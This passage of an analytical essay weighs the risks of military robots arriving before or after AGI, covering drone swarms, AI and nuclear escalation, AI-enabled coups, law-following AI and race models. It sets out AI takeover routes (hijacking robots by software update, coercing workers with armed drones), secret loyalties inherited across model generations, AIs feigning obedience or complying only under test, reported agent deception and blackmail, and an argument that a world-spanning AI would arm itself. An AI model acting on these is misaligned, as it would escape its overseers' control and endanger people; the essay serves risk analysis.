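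Delivery would be just as hard. Turchin noted that a small drone's battery lasts about ten minutes, enough to fly one or two kilometres. Ten billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh a million tonnes, and an attacker would have to carry them to within that range of every person alive. People on remote islands or in submarines might still survive.

Turchin was more pessimistic about defence. He argued that protection usually costs far more than attack and appears only after the threat does. Lasers need a clear line of sight, a swarm can wear down a net, and few people could stay in a basement for more than a few days. But armies are now spending heavily on defences, and the Pentagon has requested nearly as much for defending against unmanned systems as for buying them.

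It is also hard to see why anyone would want to kill everybody. Turchin's best answer was that it could happen without anyone wanting it. He estimated that the Soviet Union built about a hundred times as many nuclear weapons as it would have needed against an undefended America, because it expected to lose most of them to a first strike and missile defences. Rival drone armies could grow for the same reason, and a mistaken command or a hacker could then turn them on people no government had meant to attack.

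He put the chance of human extinction from drone swarms alone at about 1%, and thought humanity could survive even if drones killed nine people in ten. He thought swarms were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, in which nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, diseases would reach remote places, and drones would hunt people who had scattered.

### Nuclear weapons and military AI

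Maas and colleagues concluded that AI used around nuclear weapons is considerably more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons are. A swarm of autonomous weapons would have to grow enormously before it could kill millions, while existing nuclear arsenals can already do so if AI helps set them off. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries. They also cited an estimate that even a limited nuclear war could put two billion people at risk of starvation, because smoke would cool the climate and ruin harvests. Scientists still dispute the models behind this estimate.

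Maas and colleagues described six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. The most obvious is letting AI order a launch or choose targets. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a system that could launch its missiles with only a few people involved if sensors detected an attack and the Kremlin stopped responding. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launch decisions today, and senior American officials have said a person will always take part.

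The other five are less direct. AI could speed up a conflict so much that leaders have only minutes to decide. It could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as a power grid or an intelligence network. It could spread convincing false information during a crisis, or help hackers break into the command system itself. It could also help one country find another's hidden weapons, for example by having underwater drones follow its missile submarines. If the second country fears losing its ability to strike back, it may strike first.

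Only the last of these depends much on robots. The rest could happen without armed drones, so delaying military robots would do little to prevent them. Language models in command centres may be the greater worry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cited a 2024 study in which such models tended to recommend escalation for unclear reasons, and sometimes recommended using nuclear weapons.

Robots could still start a crisis that escalates. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) imagined a border robot that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. They also worried that governments can't tell how good these weapons are until they use them in combat. A government might spend too much for fear of falling behind, or even look for a conflict in which to test them.

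Bogosian expected armies to use machines only once they were at least as good as soldiers at avoiding errors, and he thought a clash without deaths would cause less anger. Both could be true between nuclear powers, in which case each incident might be less likely to escalate, but incidents might also become more frequent. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### How risky is each year of waiting?

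The most plausible way for robots to cause a permanent disaster is through a nuclear war that wouldn't have happened without them. The risk by this route is the extra yearly chance of nuclear war that robots cause, multiplied by the chance that such a war ruins humanity's future for good. Nobody has measured either number, but a few illustrative values show what a risk of 0.1% a year would require:

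| Extra yearly chance of nuclear war because of robots | If 1% of such wars are permanent disasters | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% a year | 0.01% a year |
| 1% | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year |

To reach 0.1% a year, robots would have to add one percentage point to the annual chance of nuclear war, and one in ten of those wars would have to be a permanent disaster. Over twenty years, robots alone would create an 18% chance of nuclear war. That seems high, though possible, because most of the six dangers don't need robots. The one-in-ten figure may also be too high. Maas and colleagues cited analyses in which humanity would probably survive even a war that killed more than 90% of people, although others argue that the survivors might never recover.

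Swarms add a little more risk. Turchin didn't give a period for his 1% estimate. If it covers a twenty-year wait, it is about 0.05% a year, but even that looks too high for the next decade, given the number of drones required.

Robots may also reduce some risks. Turchin suggested they could find terrorists making biological weapons in remote places and work in areas too contaminated for people. These benefits are real but probably small, since finding such a group depends mostly on intelligence gathering.

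A risk of about 0.01% a year therefore seems more reasonable than 0.1%, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. At that rate, even a twenty-year wait would matter less than a small change in how safely AGI arrives.

The harm from robots is still serious, even though a calculation about humanity's survival leaves out the children who died at Minab and would leave out the dead of a dozen easy invasions. Those deaths are a strong reason to restrict autonomous weapons whether AGI is near or far, but they do little to justify hurrying AGI.

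The risk also varies greatly between robots. A ground robot that carries the wounded out of a battle adds almost nothing to it, while a fleet of underwater drones that follows missile submarines could account for most of it.

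## What would armed robots add to the danger once AGI exists?

Robots that armies buy before AGI will still be in service when it arrives. AI systems could use them to take control from people (AI takeover), or a few people could use them to take control from everyone else. The robots could therefore raise p_R, the simple model's probability that AGI's arrival goes permanently wrong. An increase from 10% to 10.2% would add about as much risk as having robots for twenty years at a risk of 0.01% a year.

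### An AI that still needs human hands

A hostile AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because nobody would be left to repair its power plants or make new chips. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, made this point in January 2026. She proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. Such a population would need machines to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the chips, and maintain the buildings and the power supply.

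If people still built and repaired the power plants, even a very capable AI might struggle to replace those workers in time, because it would need robots in the right places. If good working robots are already common when such an AI appears, this limit disappears as soon as the AI controls them. Otherwise, the AI has to build the robots first, which gives people more time to notice.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not be self-sufficient by early 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought there was less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years, and his median guess was fifty years. They disagreed mainly about robots. Lee expected machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, but people would have to be on site to do the rest, such as at a particular mine in Chile. He also thought that humanoid robots were far from matching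 human hands, and that a robot that breaks down every week isn't worth buying. Cotra suspected that the robots were limited more by their software than by their bodies.

The number of people an AI would need also matters. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Lee thought it would probably take a long time to fall to thousands.

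The need for human labour protects people less than it may seem. Cotra acknowledged that AI systems might take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee could imagine an AI making all the important decisions and directing workers through cameras and earpieces, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with that.

An AI could use armed robots to force people to work for it, though neither Cotra nor Lee discussed this. Attack drones can't mine quartz or replace a transformer, so a stock of them would do almost nothing to make an AI self-sufficient, but they could threaten the people who do that work. Armed robots would therefore be most useful to an AI while it still depended on people, before it had robots that could do their work.

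Forced labour would have weaknesses too. Lee pointed out that chip factories rely on knowledge nobody has written down, such as the settings a particular machine needs. A drone guarding the factory couldn't tell whether an engineer had chosen the wrong setting on purpose, although the AI controlling it might learn to.

### One software update away

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND (Vermeer, Bonds et al., 2025), warned that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The warning covers driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots, which together far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff. The attacker could be a foreign state using AGI, or an AGI acting for itself. If many robots shared the same security flaw, the attacker could give orders to all of them.

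In their example, hijacked robots and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency crews, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Even so, it would fall well short of a takeover. To seize control of a country, an AI would have to carry out similar attacks in many places and then hold on to what it gained.

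Vermeer and colleagues worried most about robots that can move around easily, have skilful hands and carry a computer powerful enough to run AGI. They suggested a long list of possible rules, including these:

| Possible rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of robots' control software and use narrow AI instead | Prevents a robot from pursuing plans of its own |
| Require human approval before an AGI writes or downloads control software | Prevents an AGI from reprogramming robots |
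| Allow updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations | Makes it harder to hijack robots through an update |
| Block wireless signals except from authorised sources | Prevents hijacking while a robot is working |
| Require an encrypted channel for human control and a safe way to shut down | Lets people steer or stop a robot that goes wrong |
| Require robots to respond to keep-away signals | Protects places such as oil refineries |
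| Limit speed, reach and strength | Reduces the harm a robot can do |

Some of these rules have gaps. Updating by cable would slow down an outside hacker, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who controlled the manufacturer's updates, because robots would receive the hostile software at their authorised chargers. Similarly, anyone who stole the keys to the channel for human control could use it.

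Limits on a robot's body look more reliable, because a software update can't give hands to a robot built without them. Vermeer and colleagues recommended giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, and noted that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so they found few, if any, restrictions that would have no economic cost.

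These rules fit military robots badly. Vermeer and colleagues wanted to ban armed, general-purpose AGI robots in civilian life, but allowed that armies might still have them. They also left out the robots a hostile country might build for its own wars. An army has little use for a weapon too weak to hurt anyone, and it can't count on a control channel the enemy may jam. Leaving out a drone's antenna, as Russia apparently did with its Zaporizhzhia drone, prevents anyone from hijacking the drone by radio in flight, but also prevents anyone from calling it back.

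### Would a superintelligence need robots?

*Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a world with trillions of general-purpose robots in homes and factories before AGI exists. An artificial superintelligence, or ASI, would have bodies ready to use and could more easily secure the data centres it runs on. But it might have so many other routes to power that the robots would hardly matter. The writer asked which view was right and had found almost nothing on the question.

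Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists some of those other routes. An AI might hack software worldwide, manipulate people, make an enormous fortune or out-plan its opponents. It might also design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but can defeat human armies.

How much the robots add depends on how often these other methods would succeed. Suppose robots give a hostile AI a 20% chance of winning when everything else has failed. If its other methods work 95% of the time, robots raise its overall chance of winning from 95% to 96%. If they work only 5% of the time, robots raise it from 5% to 24%. Both views can therefore be right, because robots would add little to the danger from an AI that would probably win without them, but much more to the danger from a less capable one.

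A weak AI would gain little from robots, because it couldn't seize many of them or command them well. Robots should matter most to an AI that can do both but can't win without them. Cold Takes argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would still be a problem, and these AIs are the most likely to need robots.

It also matters how quickly an AI could build machines of its own:

| | It can build its own machines in weeks | It needs years |
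|---|---|---|
| AI near human level | Existing robots help only briefly, but such fast building is unlikely | Existing robots matter most |
| AI far beyond human level | Existing robots add almost nothing | Existing robots help if hacking, money and persuasion aren't enough |

Cotra thought a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots by directing people and machines in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee thought making these devices could require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. If Forethought is right that the number of robots in the world would at first take about a year to double, an AI that started with few robots would have to wait or work through people.

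If Lee's doubts about robotics are right and robot hardware improves slowly, capable robots are less likely to exist before AGI. But any that do exist would matter more, because an AI couldn't quickly replace them with something better.

The stage in which robots matter most might be short. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described a point she called parity, when removing the AIs from AI research would slow it down more than removing the people. She thought that within about a year after that point, AI research might go faster without any people. Even so, people would have very little experience of controlling such capable AI during that year.

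Cotra also expected that once AI and robots could make chips and generate power just as well without human help, every country would rely entirely on an automated military. AI systems could then easily take over if they tried. Developing AGI before military robots wouldn't prevent that. It would only keep robot armies out of the earlier stage, when an AI might still fail to take over without them.

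### Weapons and workers

Most of the robots an AI could seize would be civilian. In 2020, people bought about fifteen times as many consumer drones as the number of small drones the Pentagon now plans to buy over two years. Vermeer and colleagues also used a forecast that sales of other mobile robots, such as those that carry goods around warehouses, would reach 2.8 million by 2030, either per year or in total.

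Military robots are already armed, so an AI would need fewer of them than unarmed ones to do the same damage. But a one-way drone can attack only once, and larger machines need people to refuel, rearm and repair them. An AI that seized an army's drones would have a lot of force for a short time. It would need human or robot workers to keep control after that.

Delaying military robots until after AGI would reduce that initial force, but it wouldn't affect driverless cars, delivery drones or factory robots. If general-purpose civilian robots become common, military robots may account for only a modest part of the extra takeover risk. At present, civilian robots with useful hands are rare, so weapons account for more of it. Military robots matter much more if the danger comes from the people who command them.

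### Why rulers have needed soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) begins with the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to produce things. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If a general orders troops to surround the parliament, they may refuse or warn someone.

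A coup plotter doesn't need control of the whole army. Forethought counted more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and noted that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters could therefore stop needing soldiers' consent long before robots had replaced every soldier.

Suppose each person recruited for a coup independently has a 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 0.003% if the plan needs 100 people and 35% if it needs ten. These figures are only rough, because real soldiers influence one another and plotters often succeed by making their victory look inevitable. But a coup that needs ten people is still much easier to keep secret than one that needs a hundred.

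Forethought named three ways advanced AI could make coups more likely, one of which is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots that must obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to its successors until it reached the software in military robots. Outside inspectors might miss it, especially if the company's AI were much better than theirs.

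The third risk is that only a few people might have access to the most powerful AI. They could use it to plan a coup, hack an army's robots or design new weapons without human engineers who might expose them.

Forethought described four ways military AI could enable a coup. The robots could have a flawed chain of command, they could be secretly loyal to someone, a hacker could seize them, or a small group could quickly and secretly build its own robot force. The first three require the state's army to have already deployed such robots, which is a good reason to want few in service when AGI arrives. But Forethought expected competition between armies to lead them to deploy robots soon afterwards, so developing AGI first might only postpone these dangers.

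A coup might not need robots. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser for strategy. Plotters hack it, and it tells everyone that the coup already has the army's support. Delaying military robots would not prevent this kind of coup.

### What could a plotter do with simple robots?

Forethought was writing about AI that is better than top human experts and can fully replace soldiers. Robots with narrow autonomy could still help a plotter, but they would be less useful.

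A simple robot follows commands from whoever holds its codes. It can't distinguish an enemy headquarters from its own country's parliament, and it won't warn anyone. But if each robot needs its own operator, as most armed ground robots in Ukraine still seem to, a plotter with 1,000 robots needs about 1,000 willing people. With autonomous robots, the plotter would need far fewer.

Even a large force of simple robots would be bad at much of the work of seizing power, such as questioning people at a checkpoint or running a ministry. But they could keep troops loyal to the government away from the capital, which is often what a small rebel force most needs to do. The plotter would still need human police and officials afterwards, though robots guided by AGI could replace those people too.

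An army with 100,000 drones running narrow AI could also install better software soon after AGI arrived, as long as the drones could run it or stay connected to a computer that could. Anyone who had planned only for the old software might then badly underestimate what the drones could do.

Developing robots first could still help by giving armies time to test safeguards against coups before AGI arrives. Forethought recommended that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggested that orders pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to block them. An army could try this with simple robots, for instance by requiring codes from two separate commands before a large force can move. But this only helps if armies use the time to test such safeguards, and a country at war may prefer a faster chain of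 command.

### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

A robot guided by AGI might refuse to take part in a coup, as a good soldier would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a legal requirement that AI agents, especially those that work for governments, refuse to break the law for their bosses. The agents would otherwise serve them loyally. The paper called an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Such an agent has no fear of prison, so its main reason to obey the law is to keep its boss out of trouble.

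The danger extends beyond coups. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI warden did the same thing in an American state with strong legal immunity.

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mainly about agents that work through computers, but noted that these could steer military drones and give orders to soldiers. They thought their proposal was practical because AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, an ability that goes beyond the fixed rules of Arkin's "ethical governor". They were sceptical of simply banning AI agents from government, because citizens would lose the benefits and rival countries might use the agents anyway.

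It would be hard to know whether an armed robot controlled by AGI was really law-abiding. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepted that the law could impose duties on AI agents without treating them as legal persons, much as Spain already does with investment funds. But an AI might learn to behave lawfully only while people are testing it, which Hernandez Delgado called "performative compliance". In experiments by the AI company Anthropic, capable agents turned to deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions.

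Hernandez Delgado suggested tests to catch AIs that obey the law only in some situations, training that makes lawful conduct part of an AI's idea of itself, and close monitoring after deployment. These measures should help, but a coup is especially hard to guard against. An army could give its robots a thousand illegal orders in tests and still not know what they would do if a real president gave one. Monitoring may also come too late if the robots' first serious failure is a coup.

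Even an honest robot might not know what the law required. An AI that followed only the wording of a law could exploit its loopholes. To follow the law's purpose, it would need the kind of moral judgement that Hernandez Delgado thought the proposal was trying to avoid. Forethought asked what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. A president who declares an emergency and sends troops to the parliament may have a plausible legal argument, especially if an AI helped write it.

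Legal scholars at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 discussed the related questions of whether an AI should follow a law's text or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. AI's legal skills are improving quickly, with GPT-5 scoring almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on a leading test, but better legal reasoning wouldn't settle either question.

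Someone would have to make these choices in advance, and they would apply to every robot running the same software. A thousand soldiers would probably interpret a doubtful order differently, and some would refuse it, whereas a thousand identical robots might all make the same mistake. Using AI from several independent companies, as Forethought advises, would reduce this risk, although the advice was mainly meant to guard against secret loyalties.

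A more basic objection, raised in the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post about the idea, is that an AI that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. That reply is persuasive for military robots, because a plotter wants robots that follow one person's preferences. But law-following only helps where the law restrains rulers, since in a dictatorship a law-following robot would enforce the dictator's laws.

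### Obedience and takeover

Completely obedient robots help a person who wants to seize power, but making robots able to refuse their commanders could increase the risk of AI takeover. If a robot can overrule its commander and has bad goals, it may also ignore an order to shut down.

One partial solution is to let robots refuse orders only by stopping. A robot that puts down its weapon can't help a plotter or conquer anything for itself. But if an entire army stopped in the middle of a war, its country might lose, so an enemy would have a strong reason to look for ways to trigger a refusal. Armies might therefore resist allowing even this limited disobedience.

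A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters who rely on AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily use other people to control it. Forethought warned that plotters might unknowingly use AI systems that only pretend to obey them. If the coup succeeded, those systems could then take power from its leaders.

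Both dangers would be smaller if armies waited to deploy AGI-guided robots until people had reliable tests for hidden loyalties and false obedience. Those tests may not exist when AGI first arrives. If they take another five years to develop, robots deployed in AGI's first year would come after AGI but still four years too early.

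## When would military AI help or harm the long-run outcome?

Goertzel wrote in 2009 that battlebots might help bring about a peaceful Singularity in some scenarios, but he didn't describe any. Later writers have suggested scenarios in which military strength protects a country while a careful project finishes AGI, a government builds AGI more securely than companies would, or one power becomes so dominant that major wars end. Military AI could also spoil an outcome that might otherwise have been good. A race between armed rivals could lead developers to neglect safety, and an AI that has to fight could come to care mostly about winning.

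### Can an army buy time for careful work?

A country with strong forces has less to fear from falling a few months behind a rival, so its AGI developers could be careful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for the military part of this idea. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and doubted that human institutions were mature enough to handle it.

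The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic's CEO wanted democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He feared that autocracies would oppress their citizens with swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that advises on strategy. He was less sure whether democracies should have autonomous weapons too. His main worry was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", and such concentrated control also makes coups by robot forces possible. The Decoder added that critics had pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract, which gives the company a financial interest in military AI.

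*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Amodei should have worried about aggressive countries rather than autocratic ones. An autocratic government mistreats its own people, but it threatens other countries only if it is also aggressive. This distinction is fair, and it weakens the case for arming against every autocracy. It is less reassuring over the long run, because a government that seems peaceful today may become aggressive once it has weapons nobody can resist.

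The weakest step is the assumption that developers would use the extra time for safety. Even if an army can deter a foreign government, it can't stop American companies from racing each other. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticizes Amodei for treating the commercial race as a force of nature, when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

Timing is also a problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that if progress continues at its present pace, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. If he is right, new robot forces would be unlikely to be ready before AGI. A careful project would then rely mostly on existing weapons for protection, including nuclear weapons.

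### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubted that a country could protect such a project by force. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

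They saw this weakness as the basis for a different kind of deterrence, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If one state tries to get far ahead in AI, its rivals have two reasons to stop it. It might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and dominate them. So rivals would sabotage the project, and each state would hold back because it expected this. The possible attacks form a ladder:

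1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how far the project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training, so that the finished AI performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs physically destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought the result might be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. That could help the long-run outcome by leaving more time for safety research, but it wouldn't let one careful project finish first, because a rival that considered it too dangerous would sabotage it too. To get past the stalemate, states would need a way to check on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested AI inspectors that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility is building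 a forbidden kind of model.

Military robots play a small part in this plan, since spies, hackers and missiles could do nearly all of the sabotage. But Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make their own drones. If states followed all of this advice, they would deploy military robots while holding back the most advanced AI. That is close to developing the robots first, though Hendrycks and colleagues did not present it as a choice about order.

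*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also considers deterrence a promising strategy because it slows both sides down, but identifies several weaknesses. Deterrence would probably delay advanced AI without stopping it permanently. Threats of sabotage could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

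The simple model of the two orders gives a rough estimate of how much escalation risk such a standoff could carry and still be worthwhile. Suppose the added danger of nuclear war creates a 0.1% yearly risk of permanent disaster, the rate the model first used for robots. Over ten years, that would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 1%. If the risk from AGI starts at 10%, the standoff is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk below about 9.1%. Ten years of extra safety work could plausibly do that, but not if states spent those years hiding their projects from one another.

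### Would a government build AGI more safely?

A government could guard AGI software as it guards nuclear secrets. It could order a halt to training without worrying about shareholders, and it could merge competing companies into one project so they no longer had to race. Some participants in a forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* mentioned such advantages. One thought private contractors would probably have weaker cybersecurity than government laboratories. Others suggested that companies concerned about safety might want to work with the government to gain more say over the pace of development.

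In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this would be a serious mistake. They argued that satellites would easily spot a huge desert compound full of AI chips. Many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, so the project would have to either do without them or trust them with its secrets. China would not let the United States finish unopposed, since either an American success or an American accident could be a disaster for China. They expected such a project to usually end in extreme escalation, and at worst in human extinction.

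Their argument is strongest against a project that openly aims at world dominance. It is weaker against a government that only inspects private laboratories or helps them keep out spies, measures that rivals might even welcome. But the danger from China is also the most likely reason for a government to start its own project. A government that builds AGI because it is afraid of losing will find it hard to order a pause, even if it has the legal power to do so. Secrecy would also keep out independent scientists who might notice a mistake.

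### One power that ends war

In the most ambitious favourable scenario, a single winner becomes what Bostrom called a "singleton", one decision-making authority at the highest level that can solve all major global coordination problems. It could be a world government, a dominant state or an AI. With no rivals left to fight, it could end war between great powers and prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

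In *The Singleton Paradox*, written for a military readership, Zweibelson (2023) wrote that an AI singleton could end some forty centuries of organised human violence, or start a catastrophic war between a country that had one and the countries still trying to build one. Suppose the United States, Israel and China were all close to building one. The first singleton might persuade the other two countries to give up, perhaps by offering to protect everybody, or it might launch a nuclear attack on them before they could finish. Nuclear deterrence has so far depended on human leaders who mostly share a wish to survive, and Zweibelson doubted that it would work the same way if an AI made the decisions.

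The scenario is therefore weakest just before anyone wins, when rivals that expect to lose everything have a strong reason to attack while they still can. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two examples from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

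Robots with narrow autonomy probably couldn't produce a singleton. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished between "subnuclear dominance", in which a country can defeat others in ordinary wars but still fears their nuclear weapons, and a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. They listed next-generation drones as a possible source of subnuclear dominance. A country with that advantage could invade weak neighbours more easily, but it couldn't abolish war between nuclear powers. For that, it would need something like a perfect missile shield or a way to find every hidden missile submarine. AGI might make these possible, so an end to such wars would be more likely to come from AGI, or from robots designed with its help, than from robots built before it.

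Even a peaceful singleton might be bad for humanity. Zweibelson imagined people living in a zoo whose bars they can't see. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI surveillance to become a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow. This could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if nobody died, because it would permanently limit what humanity could become.

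### How a race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. It has these parts:

- c is a team's capability, a random number between zero and a maximum, μ.
- s is the amount of safety the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, because safety work slows a team down.
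- The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.
- e is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

If e is 1, a team thinks that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, that one leads by 0.2 and that e is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It would then face more than a 70% chance of disaster, but it prefers this to certain defeat, which it values at zero. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2. The other team can't choose a level below zero, so the leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

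If e is only 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. The other team could still win by choosing a level just under 0.2, but winning would then be worth only about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.4 × 0.5), so the other team gains nothing by lowering its safety level. The chance of disaster falls to 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

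The table applies the model's rules to different races, with μ set at 1. It shows the average chance of disaster:

| Enmity and knowledge | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1, no team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| e = 1, every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, no team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| e = 0.5, every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

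More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does. In that case only highly capable teams take precautions, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

Surprisingly, the race in their model was safest when no team knew how capable any team was, including itself. Teams without this information choose a level of safety that suits an average race, while teams that know they are nearly tied cut their safety almost to zero.

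This seems to count against MAIM, which depends on states knowing how far their rivals have got. But teams in the model can respond to bad news only by speeding up, while states under MAIM can also sabotage the leader or agree to stop. Inspections are therefore most useful when a state can respond in one of these other ways, and could do harm if it can only speed up.

In the model, greater hostility between national AGI projects could also cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. If governments merged five competing teams into two national ones, but this raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at about 67%, assuming every team knew all the teams' capabilities.

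These percentages are not forecasts, because real developers can change their minds during a race and some safety work makes an AI more useful instead of slowing it down. The percentages also depend heavily on μ. If capability varied twice as much between teams, the 50% in the table would fall to zero.

The assumption about enmity is easier to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expresses the view of someone whose e is 1 or more. They feared that officials who thought this way would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

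Armstrong and colleagues did not write about robots, but their model suggests that military robots would make an AGI race worse if they raised enmity between the competitors. Robots that threaten a rival's nuclear forces raise enmity because they make defeat more frightening. Robots that only help a country to defend its own territory could lower it, because the country could feel fairly safe even if someone else built AGI first. But many robots can be used for both purposes, and a nervous rival will probably assume they are meant for attack.

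### An AI shaped by war

A race affects how carefully people build an AI, and a military project might also affect the AI's goals. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger expected military projects to have an advantage in the race, because an AI that helps its owners gain power can rely on their help until they have won, while one that rebels early has to escape from its makers and improve itself at the same time. They thought the owners who most wanted such an AI would probably be soldiers, or people with similar aims.

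The AI would then be good at violence and might prefer it to negotiation. Turchin and Denkenberger compared this to a defence industry that lobbies its government for more military action. The AI could also keep preparing for war after defeating its enemies, in case new ones appeared. Their main example of a good aim lost in this way was the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives and then spent a huge share of its wealth on weapons.

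They also quoted a character in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, who predicts that an arms race will end with each side building a giant strategic computer. The better computer can plan further ahead, so each keeps asking for more money and more control. If parliament stops to debate the expense, the other side may get ahead, so parliament has to be abolished. People in this story hand over power to a machine gradually, without ever deciding to, because each delay looks dangerous.

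The general point about speed is convincing. The claim that military work would give an AI warlike values is harder to support. Armies care a great deal about obedience and predictability, so an officer may be less willing than a company to tolerate unexpected behavior from an AI. A military project could therefore produce an AI that is easier to control but is given more dangerous orders.

Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that autonomous weapons might be the safest part of military AI. They worried more about systems that plan whole wars, design weapons, carry out cyberattacks or warn of a nuclear attack. A government that delayed all armed robots could still build these other systems.

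### Would a benevolent AI arm itself?

Turchin and Denkenberger made a stronger claim too, that AGI could become military AI even if no army had anything to do with it. Their argument has four main steps:

1. An AI with goals that cover the whole world will conflict with people, states or other AIs that want something else.
2. It can't be sure of achieving its goals while a rival is able to stop it.
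3. It will therefore want power over its rivals, including ones that may appear later.
4. To get this power, it needs ways to defeat them, so it arms itself.

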